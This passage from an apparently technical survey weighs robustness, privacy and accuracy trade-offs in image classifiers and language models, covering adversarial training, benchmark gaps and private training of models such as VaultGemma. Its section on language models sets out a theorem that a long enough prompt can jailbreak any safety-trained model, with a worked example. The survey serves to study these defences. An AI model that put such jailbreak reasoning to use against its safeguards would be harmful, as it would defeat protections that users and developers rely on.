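More data or a bigger model would not remove this trade-off, because it holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of how the inputs arise. But the loss of accuracy is never more than 1 − p, because a classifier can always rely on the strong feature. The maximum loss is five percentage points at p = 0.95 and a tenth of a point at p = 0.999. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that security *greatly* reduces accuracy, unless the robust features of real tasks are poor.

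### Errors near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed alteration to change the label. The equation holds for every classifier and does not by itself imply a trade-off, since both terms could be zero.

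Accuracy and robustness conflict when the classes are so interleaved that an accurate boundary has to run close to the data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class alternates in stripes of width r. The perfect classifier has a clean error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any input into the next stripe. A classifier that always answers +1 has a clean error and a robust error of 50%, and no classifier can have a lower robust error. The trade-off is again unavoidable, and it is much larger than in the task with strong and weak features.

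Zhang and colleagues turned the equation into a training method called TRADES. It minimises a penalty for wrong answers on ordinary inputs plus a penalty for answers that change when the input changes by up to r. A setting, λ, controls the balance between the two penalties. In the striped example, a very large λ leads to the perfect classifier and a λ near zero leads to the constant one. A developer can use λ to choose between accuracy and robustness, but this does not show that real tasks require this choice.

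### Whether real classes are far enough apart

Pictures of cats and dogs may not be interleaved like those stripes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images of different classes are to each other in four datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in brightness at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

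| Dataset | Usual limit on the attacker (r) | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

These distances are between training images. The distances from test images to training images are slightly larger. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues left out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

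If an alteration can move an image by at most r and the classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust by assigning each input to the class with the nearest member. An altered image is at most r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is a consequence of current training methods and is "not intrinsic" to the task. They point out that the two classes overlap in the task of Tsipras and colleagues because the noise there has no limit.

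However, distances between sampled images are weak evidence about the classes as a whole. A sample from the task with strong and weak features would pass the same test. Among 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest two of opposite classes would differ by about 4 in some feature, because two random inputs almost always differ a lot somewhere. That is about 70 times the 0.06 the attacker needs, yet no classifier for this task is both robust and highly accurate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about the underlying classes requires the samples to be representative. They also constructed networks that are accurate and robust on some of the datasets, but this does not show how to train such a network without knowing the answers.

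Human eyesight is better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that attackers' changes are usually too small for people to notice, so people already classify images both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than models on some image benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, human-level accuracy is compatible with robustness, but the last few points of accuracy above that level may not be.

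### Too little data

A robust and accurate classifier may exist but still be hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ, where θ is a vector of length √d. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to the fourth root of d. One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy against attacks of size r requires about r²√d examples, up to a constant, when r is neither tiny nor very large. If the number of examples falls short of this by more than a logarithmic factor, no learning method does much better under attack than always giving the same answer.

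This is because a classifier learned from one example is mostly noise. The simplest method takes the example as its estimate of θ and scores new inputs by how well they line up with that estimate. On ordinary inputs, the noise in the estimate does little harm because it is unrelated to the noise in the input, so their products largely cancel out. But an attacker who knows the estimate can shift every coordinate of the input in whichever direction lowers the score, so the effects add up. Averaging n examples reduces the noise by a factor of √n. Once n is around r²√d, the attacker can no longer change most answers.

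For a fixed r, the extra data needed grows with √d, which is 100 for inputs of 10,000 numbers and 1,000 for inputs of a million. The loss comes from a shortage of data, since the same method is both accurate and robust with enough examples. A better algorithm cannot make up for the missing examples, so a developer with a fixed dataset may be unable to avoid the loss.

How much extra data robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues make every coordinate either −1 or +1, much as most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 removes small alterations, so it needs no more data than ordinary learning does.

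Raghunathan and colleagues explain why robust training can reduce clean accuracy even when its additional examples all have correct labels. The following numbers fit their three-dimensional illustration. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and a learner has seen only the input (0, 0, 1), for which y is 1. Many rules fit, and the learner picks the one with the smallest coefficients, y = x₃. Robust training then adds the input (1, 1, 0), for which y is also 1. The smallest rule that fits both is

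y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃

The coefficient of x₁ has moved halfway from 0 to its true value, but the coefficient of x₂, which was correct at 0, is now off by ½. If x₂ has more than three times the variance of x₁, predictions on ordinary inputs get worse overall. A third example, such as (0, 1, 0), would determine the true rule and remove the conflict.

The missing examples need not have labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a second model learns to reproduce those labels even when the inputs are altered. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise, this method gives a clean error no higher than that of ordinary training and the lowest possible robust error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that robust self-training also removes most of the trade-off when fitting a staircase-shaped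 curve. Unlabelled data are usually cheap, so security should not cost much where these results apply.

It is less certain whether these proofs apply to neural networks. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, which fits their explanation. Tsipras and colleagues report nearly the opposite pattern, especially on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there was little training data and reduced it when there was plenty.

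### The law of robustness

Robustness may require more parameters as well as more data. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measure robustness by steepness, L, the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. A small L means that small alterations have small effects. Solving n equations usually takes n unknowns, so a model with about n parameters can fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke prove that fitting them *smoothly* takes about nd parameters, where d is the dimension of the inputs. More generally, a model with m parameters has, up to constants and logarithms,

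L ≥ √(nd/m)

The proof starts with a single function of steepness L. In high dimensions, such a function gives almost the same output on nearly all inputs, a property related to isoperimetry. If the labels are random, the function's chance of fitting all n examples is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with m parameters can represent roughly e^m noticeably different functions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits unless m is at least nd/L². The bound is close to the best possible, because n(d + 1) parameters are enough to store every example with its label and put a smooth bump at each one.

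The theorem requires inputs that are spread out like points on a high-dimensional sphere, or that are a mixture of such groups. The labels must also contain some noise, and the model must fit the training data more closely than a general rule could given that noise, so it has to memorise some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that the theorem does not apply if training stops before this point.

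MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. But digits don't fill the space of all possible pixel patterns, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest an effective dimension between 15 and 150. Multiplying n by that dimension gives 0.9 to 9 million parameters. In earlier experiments they cite, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law comes closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per example, which would give 60,000, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative".

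The choice of effective dimension matters even more for ImageNet, a set of 14 million photographs. Bubeck and Sellke take it to be about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, and conclude that good robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would reduce nd, the required number of parameters, to 560 million. Networks of that size already existed.

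The law does not prevent a large enough model from being both accurate and smooth, but a larger model needs more computation. Training a large model and compressing it into a small one does not avoid this requirement, because the small model is subject to nearly the same bound. The extra computation is therefore needed every time someone uses the model. Robustness to inputs altered after training requires a large model, whereas size is a weakness under Hoang's theorem on poisoning. The two results are compatible because they concern different attacks, but a developer who fears both cannot simply choose the largest or the smallest model.

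### Later versions of the law

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption that inputs are spread out like points on a sphere. For arbitrary data in a bounded space, they prove only that L is at least about √(n/m), so the number of parameters required falls from nd to n. They stress that having this many parameters is necessary but may not be sufficient. The result is consistent with their observation that models with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

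Their second bound is that L must be at least about n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. As more examples fill a bounded space, some with conflicting noisy labels end up close together, and a function that fits them all has to change steeply between them. With 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 1.01 in 784 dimensions and 3 in 10 dimensions. With 10 billion examples in 10 dimensions, it is 10.

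More data therefore hurts in this theorem but helps in that of Schmidt and colleagues, because Wu's learner memorises the noise while Schmidt's averages it away. Wu and colleagues have proved that when data are very plentiful relative to their dimension, smoothness necessarily trades off against fitting noisy labels. A developer could give up fitting noise with little loss, since it is not the same as accuracy on new inputs.

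Advice about dimension also conflicts. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, argue informally that real data vary in only a few directions, so training leaves a classifier's behaviour in all other directions close to random. The classifier's boundary is then likely to pass near the data in at least one of those other directions. They suggest compressing inputs into fewer dimensions. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, suggests the same as one way around theorems that vulnerability is inevitable, since each theorem stops applying when one of its assumptions is false. For very large datasets, Wu and colleagues recommend either training on less data or padding the inputs with extra dimensions.

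Bubeck and Sellke's law concerns the fit to the training data, and they left its connection to accuracy under attack on new data as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, establish part of that connection. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, which no model can predict, and let T be the average squared error on the clean training data. The robust error on new data then exceeds the robust error on the training data by at least

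σ² − (√T + Lr)²

The error on new data cannot fall below σ². On the training data, an alteration of size r can move the output by at most Lr, so a smooth model that has memorised noise keeps its training error low even under attack. With σ² = 0.04, T = 0.01, L = 1 and r = 0.03, the error under attack is at least 0.023 higher on new data than on the training data. A developer who judged this model's security on its training data would underestimate its error under attack by more than half.

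More and colleagues use this gap to recover Wu's bound of n^(1/d) on steepness. For models with a small robust error, the minimum steepness also depends on r. Neither result directly involves the number of parameters, so they do not add to the evidence that robustness requires more resources. Both results hold for squared error, and More and colleagues leave classification losses and experiments to future work.

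### Language models

A jailbreak can be any text at all, so limits on small numerical changes say little about chatbots. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a different argument. They treat a language model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad writer before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small but usually not zero. The model continues a text as its apparent author would, so every sentence typical of the bad writer increases that writer's weight. The odds of the bad writer start at α/(1 − α). If each such sentence multiplies them by at least e^β on average, n sentences multiply them by about e^(βn). With α at one in a million and β = 1, around 14 sentences make the odds even, and 19 bring the bad writer's weight to 99%.

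Wolf and colleagues prove that, for any α above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad writer. Putting a protective instruction before the user's text does not rule this out, nor does generating several answers and picking the best-behaved one. The theorem assumes that the two writers remain distinguishable however long the text gets, and that the attacker can make the prompt long enough. It does not cover a separate program that blocks suspicious prompts or answers.

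The theorem limits security but does not involve accuracy. The remedy it leaves open is to remove the unwanted behaviour completely. This might also remove useful knowledge, since a model that knows no chemistry cannot explain how to make a poison or a medicine, but the theorem does not address this. It therefore does not show that security trades off against accuracy or requires more resources.

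Helpfulness does appear in a later result. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, analyse steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, to push it towards refusing harmful requests, for example. Let s be the strength of the push. Let B be the model's behaviour score, from −1 (always bad) to +1 (always good), and H its probability of answering an unrelated question correctly. B₀ and H₀ are their values without steering. The theorems say that

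B ≥ tanh(as + artanh B₀)

H ≤ H₀ / (H₀ + c(1 − H₀)(1 + ks²))

where a, c and k are constants that depend on the model and the question. For illustration, take a = 1, c = 1, k = 0.5, B₀ = −0.5 and H₀ = 90%. At s = 1, the behaviour score is at least 0.42 and helpfulness at most 86%. At s = 2 the figures are 0.90 and 75%. With weak steering, doubling the strength roughly doubles the gain in behaviour but quadruples the drop in the limit on helpfulness, so Wolf and colleagues recommend steering gently.

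That advice depends on their experiments as well as the theorem. The second formula gives only an upper limit on helpfulness, so it proves that strong steering does harm but not that weak steering does little harm. In their tests on factual questions and coding, helpfulness did fall slowly at first.

Both theorems also depend on assumptions about steering. The first assumes that the added vector cleanly separates good answers from bad ones inside the model. The second assumes that the vector acts like random noise on unrelated questions, and this noise makes the model less helpful. A method that changed only the harmful behaviour would not add such noise, so the result establishes a current trade-off for steering but does not settle whether other defences have one.

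## Experiments with image classifiers

Researchers have mostly measured the loss of accuracy in real classifiers with a single defence, adversarial training. It works as a loop. For each batch of training images, a program searches for the allowed alteration that raises the model's loss the most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Training therefore looks for the parameters θ that minimise

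average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y is its correct label and δ changes each pixel value by at most r.

The search for the worst δ is only approximate. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), the search starts from a random change to the image. The program calculates whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, then moves every value by 2/255 of the brightness range in the direction that raises the loss. It pulls any value more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, so a pixel with a brightness of 100 stays between 92 and 108. After ten rounds, the model trains on the resulting image. A training step with this search takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, so adversarial training requires more resources even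 if it doesn't reduce accuracy.

### How RobustBench scores models

Because the search is approximate, a model may learn to foil that search while remaining open to other attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) therefore tests every model on its public leaderboard with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Some use the model's gradients and others use only its outputs. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. The leaderboard generally excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation on each input, since these often hinder the attacker's search without making the model much more robust.

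An ordinary network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Four published defences do hardly better, with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack can be too high. The MeanSparse model scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put the model in first place, but an adaptive attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The robust accuracies below are therefore upper estimates.

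### The gap in clean accuracy

The leaderboard ranks robust models against each other, so it does not show how much accuracy they gave up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones, across four tracks that each have their own dataset and limit on the attacker. One baseline is the best ordinary model published for the dataset. Another is an ordinary model with the same architecture (the type and arrangement of layers) as the robust model. The gaps are in percentage points of clean accuracy.

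| Track | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to same architecture | Exact matches only | Ten most robust: mean gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value within 8/255 | 98 | 53% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, whole change at most 0.5 long | 20 | 76% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value within 8/255 | 38 | 32% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
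| ImageNet, each pixel value within 4/255 | 30 | 47% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes instead of ten. The ten most robust models on it in each track are also less accurate than the median ordinary model, by 4.6 to 15.1 points on average.

Bunzel mentions two cases in which a robust model is more accurate than its same-architecture baseline, by 0.40 points on the second CIFAR-10 track and by 0.39 on ImageNet. Neither is good evidence that a model can gain robustness without losing accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model has 70 layers and was trained on extra data, while its baseline has 40 layers and is half as wide. Two other networks of the robust model's size also beat that baseline, by even less. The ImageNet case is almost certainly a model with no defence. RobustBench lists one such network for reference, with 76.52% clean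 accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and Bunzel's averages only make sense if the 30 ImageNet models include it. Without it, the mean gap to the same architecture would be about 8.8 points.

The gap has not shrunk steadily. On the first CIFAR-10 track, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024, while that of the best ordinary model rose from 93.6% to 99.5%. The gap grew from 6.4 points in 2018 to 14.9 in 2020, then fell to 8.1 in 2024. On ImageNet, it fell from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024. Bunzel's data include no robust models from after 2024.

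### How far to trust these gaps

The best ordinary models lead partly because they were trained on additional data. Bunzel tried to correct for this by excluding such models, but the labels used to identify them are unreliable. After filtering, the top ImageNet score is still 91.0%, achieved by CoCa, which learned from billions of images outside ImageNet. The comparison between models with the same architecture is fairer.

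For 94 models in that comparison, Bunzel found no published score for the exact architecture and used a related network's score instead. On CIFAR-100, that score seems to come from the wrong dataset. Bunzel places the most robust model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the same score Bunzel uses for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A smaller ordinary network of the same family scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap only 5.6 points. The average gap of 14.0 points for exact matches avoids this mistake but covers just ten models.

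Other flaws make the gap look too small. Many robust models were trained on far more images than their ordinary baselines, which would probably improve with the same data. The averages also include failed defences. The smallest gap among exact matches on the first CIFAR-10 track is 2.2 points, and it appears to belong to a defence with a robust accuracy of 1.35%. The next smallest is 2.3 points, for a network with 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% robust accuracy.

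Nearly all these models also use adversarial training, so their gaps may not apply to other defences. Rodriguez-Munoz, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, instead trained networks with a penalty for loss that changes sharply when the image changes slightly. On ImageNet, this reached 52% robust accuracy, compared with 56% for the best adversarial training, and used 60% as much computation. For the same architecture, RobustBench lists clean accuracies of 77.8% with the penalty and 76.2% with adversarial training. The penalty therefore saves computation, but it only trades some robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

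### More data and larger models

Better training methods have helped surprisingly little when the data and the network stay the same. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that making smaller alterations to training images near the decision boundary improves clean accuracy and makes almost no difference to robustness. Their method does this and also trains the model to respond consistently to blends of altered images. They compared it with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using a small 18-layer network.

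| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging (2018) | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.27% | 50.75% |
| Wang and colleagues' method (2026) | 82.76% | 51.65% |

The 2026 method beats the 2025 one on both scores, but its clean accuracy is still below that of the 2018 method. Extra training data makes a bigger difference. RobustBench lists a 2021 model with the same architecture, trained on 100 million images from a generative model, that reached 87.35% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy, about 5 and 7 points more than the 2026 method. This supports the explanation by Schmidt and colleagues and by Raghunathan and colleagues that much of the loss comes from a shortage of data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also lists extra unlabelled data among the remedies, though it calls the trade-off "hard to handle".

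Bartoldson and colleagues took this approach furthest. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and they trained their best model on 300 million synthetic ones. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard. To find out how much further scale could go, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images and fitted the formula

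loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss here combines errors on ordinary and altered images. E is the part that remains however large N and D become. More realistic synthetic images reduce both B and E.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. That is up to a billion times as much computation as the study's best model needed, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. Still, it suggests that a developer using today's methods cannot reach human-level robustness just by spending more on computing.

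The 90% limit is partly due to the test itself. In a small study, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked images "correctly", because the attack had changed what the others seemed to show. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. A classifier that matched human judgment would also be marked wrong on those images. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore argue that attacks should produce only images that still fit their labels.

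### Mixing two classifiers

A developer can also combine a robust classifier with an accurate one. *MixedNUTS* (2024) describes a way to do so without further training. Robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The method increases this difference in confidence, then averages the two classifiers' probabilities. The robust classifier has the most influence when its confidence is high, and the accurate one has more influence when it is not. The table compares the mixture with the most robust single model on each dataset, using scores from RobustBench, including its CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

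| Dataset | Single model: clean / robust | Mixture: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.68% / 73.71% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.62% / 59.68% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. Recovering this accuracy takes more computing resources, because the developer has to run two networks on every image. The CIFAR-10 mixture has about 500 million parameters, compared with 267 million for a typical large robust network. Its accurate network also trained on large outside datasets, so some of the gain comes from extra data.

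### Size without adversarial training

Larger models may become more robust even if nobody trains them to resist attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if it made a model mislabel an image that it had previously labelled correctly. For a model with N parameters, the average attack success rate in per cent was roughly

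141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀ N

so a model ten times as large had a success rate about 13 points lower. Ten times as much training data lowered it by about 3 points. But larger models usually train on more data, and when Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, the benefit of data fell to half a point while that of size stayed at 12.5. Quality also mattered. The most robust model, with an attack success rate of 10.3%, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many.

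Larger models are usually more accurate too, so accuracy and this kind of robustness probably improve together. But the attacks were weak. They were random changes to colour and brightness, geometric shapes laid over the picture, manipulated objects, natural corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings. None searched for the change that would most harm a particular model. The results therefore show more about how models cope with unusual pictures than with an opponent. RobustBench's ordinary network labels 73% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none after AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave testing whether the trend holds for attacks that use gradients to future work.

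### Necessary or current

The best evidence against a large necessary trade-off is that clean and robust accuracy have risen together. The 2018 model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. Six years later, Bartoldson and colleagues' model had 93.68% and 73.71%. Nobody could have improved both if the 2018 model had already reached the limit of what is possible. At least 6.5 points of its accuracy loss therefore came from the methods or resources of the time rather than from a necessary trade-off.

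The cause of the remaining gap is less clear. According to RobustBench, there are more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, yet none of the robust CIFAR models that Bunzel compared with a baseline of exactly the same architecture matched that baseline's accuracy. A necessary trade-off would explain this, but so would a weakness shared by adversarial training methods. Human eyesight suggests that much of the gap is avoidable, except perhaps for the last few points above human accuracy.

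These models are also only partly secure, despite the accuracy they gave up. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard still mislabels 26% of images when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to about 3% of the brightness range, and the most robust CIFAR-100 model mislabels 57%. These figures fit El-Mhamdi and colleagues' pessimism about security better than their claim that security greatly reduces accuracy, at least on CIFAR-10.

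### Why small alterations are a narrow test

A real attacker rarely has to keep every pixel within 3% of its original value. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a moderation filter can crop it, recolour it or cover part of it, as long as people still recognise what it shows.

Robustness to small alterations does not necessarily carry over to other changes, such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones labelled only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, but a developer who relied on it could make a car's vision worse in fog. Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a network on pictures partly covered by coloured shapes. It learned to handle new arrangements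 of the shapes but not new colours.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined 21 robust ImageNet models and found that resistance to small alterations does not guarantee human-like categories. An attacker may therefore still find pictures that people and the model classify differently, without using small alterations.

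## Experiments with private training and poisoned data in language models

The theorems about averaging do not establish how much accuracy a real language model would lose by being private or resistant to poisoned data. Researchers have now measured the loss from privacy directly. Their work on poisoning has mostly measured how easily attacks succeed, and those results are little help in estimating how much accuracy would be lost by stopping them.

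### How private training works

At each step, ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes each example's gradient and moves the parameters against the average. The standard method of private training, called DP-SGD, makes two changes. It clips the gradients, which means shortening any that exceed a fixed length to exactly that length, and it adds random noise to their average. With the maximum length set to 1, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, write the result as

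g = (1/B) · [clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B)] + σz

where B is the number of examples in the batch, g₁ to g_B are their gradients, z is a list of independent random numbers, one per parameter, and σ sets the amount of noise. Clipping ensures that removing one example changes the sum by at most 1, so a fixed amount of noise can hide the change.

Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy. An example that the model does not yet fit tends to have a long gradient, so clipping removes the most from the examples the model could learn the most from, such as a page about a rare disease. The noise affects every parameter, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the average of the clipped gradients is never longer than 1.

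Suppose a model has a billion parameters, each example's gradient is limited to a length of 1, and the noise added to the sum of the gradients has a standard deviation of 0.6 per parameter. The noise in the average gradient is then about 19 times as long as the longest possible average with a batch of 1,000 examples, but only 4% as long with a batch of 500,000. Even 4% can matter, because gradients partly cancel and the real average is much shorter than 1. Private training therefore uses very large batches, which take a lot of computing.

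### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter language model that Google trained with almost exactly these settings. When it was released, it was the largest language model with downloadable weights that had been trained privately from the start. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter. The usual rule for using computing power efficiently in ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter.

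VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of 2, so including any one sequence in the training data can make an outcome at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. To test for memorisation, Google took about a million training passages, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. A continuation counted as memorised if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. Google found no memorised passages in VaultGemma, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model it tested.

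VaultGemma is much less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Google also compared it with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The last column shows the share of Gemma 3's score that VaultGemma loses, after subtracting from both scores what random guessing would earn on the multiple-choice tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) | Share lost |
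|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 72% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 61% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 42% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – | 20% |

Google concludes that private training today produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. On HellaSwag, VaultGemma still scores below GPT-2. It loses the most accuracy on TriviaQA. This fits Feldman's theory that a model must memorise rare examples, since many trivia answers appear in few documents.

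Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B, because Google also trained VaultGemma on short sequences, with an older recipe and the data it had assembled for the older Gemma 2 models. A non-private model with the same data, recipe and size would be a fairer comparison.

Because the guarantee covers sequences rather than people, someone whose writing fills 100 sequences gets a bound of e²⁰⁰, which is no protection. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counts each copy separately, so even one short document may have a bound as weak as e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. A useful guarantee for each person would require more noise or data from more people, and with the same data it would probably have lowered the scores further.

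### What more data and computing can buy

McKenna and colleagues studied how much of the loss a developer could recover with more resources. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to guess missing words, both without noise and with 18 levels of noise, and estimated the lowest loss for each combination of computing, data and ε.

The best private model was much smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² arithmetic operations for training, it had about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ without privacy. A bigger model has more parameters for the noise to disturb and leaves less computing for large batches.

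In private training, more computing helps only up to a point. With one sequence from each of 100 million people and a privacy guarantee of ε = 1, the loss nearly stops falling at around 10²⁰ operations, where the best model has 114 million parameters. To reduce the loss much further, the developer has to find more people or accept a weaker guarantee. Ordinary training has no such limit in practice. Even at ε = 1,000, which formally protects nobody, the best balance between data and model size is closer to the balance at ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training.

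McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well with differential privacy would take 10²³ operations, data from a billion people and an ε of about 10. In ordinary training, two billion examples could support a model with 20 billion parameters.

Both of their private examples have about one person per parameter. El-Mhamdi and colleagues inferred a similar requirement from their lower bound, namely that accurate private training needs more users than parameters. If the pattern held, the world's population would support a private model with about eight billion parameters. But two examples with different values of ε are weak evidence for such a rule, and the larger one extrapolates beyond the models they trained. A private model may also be accurate enough for its purpose with fewer parameters than competing non-private models.

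A developer can thus recover part of the lost accuracy with more resources, but this takes data from new people as well as money. Another part of the loss was due to the training methods in use at the time. McKenna and colleagues chose better settings for model size, batch size and number of steps, and matched the results of common settings using a fifth to a hundredth of the computing. Google used a refined version of their method to plan VaultGemma and predicted its final loss to within 1%.

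### False statements after private training

In September 2026, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested what a private model writes when it lacks a fact, which a multiple-choice test does not show. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, they used GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters. Its training data are public and end in 2020, so they could be sure that it had not been trained on articles created later. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI and 231 about science created after 2020. Then they gave it the titles of those articles and had it write the text.

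A program called FactScore split each generated article into short claims and checked each one against the real article. Each score is the percentage of claims that passed.

| Training of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

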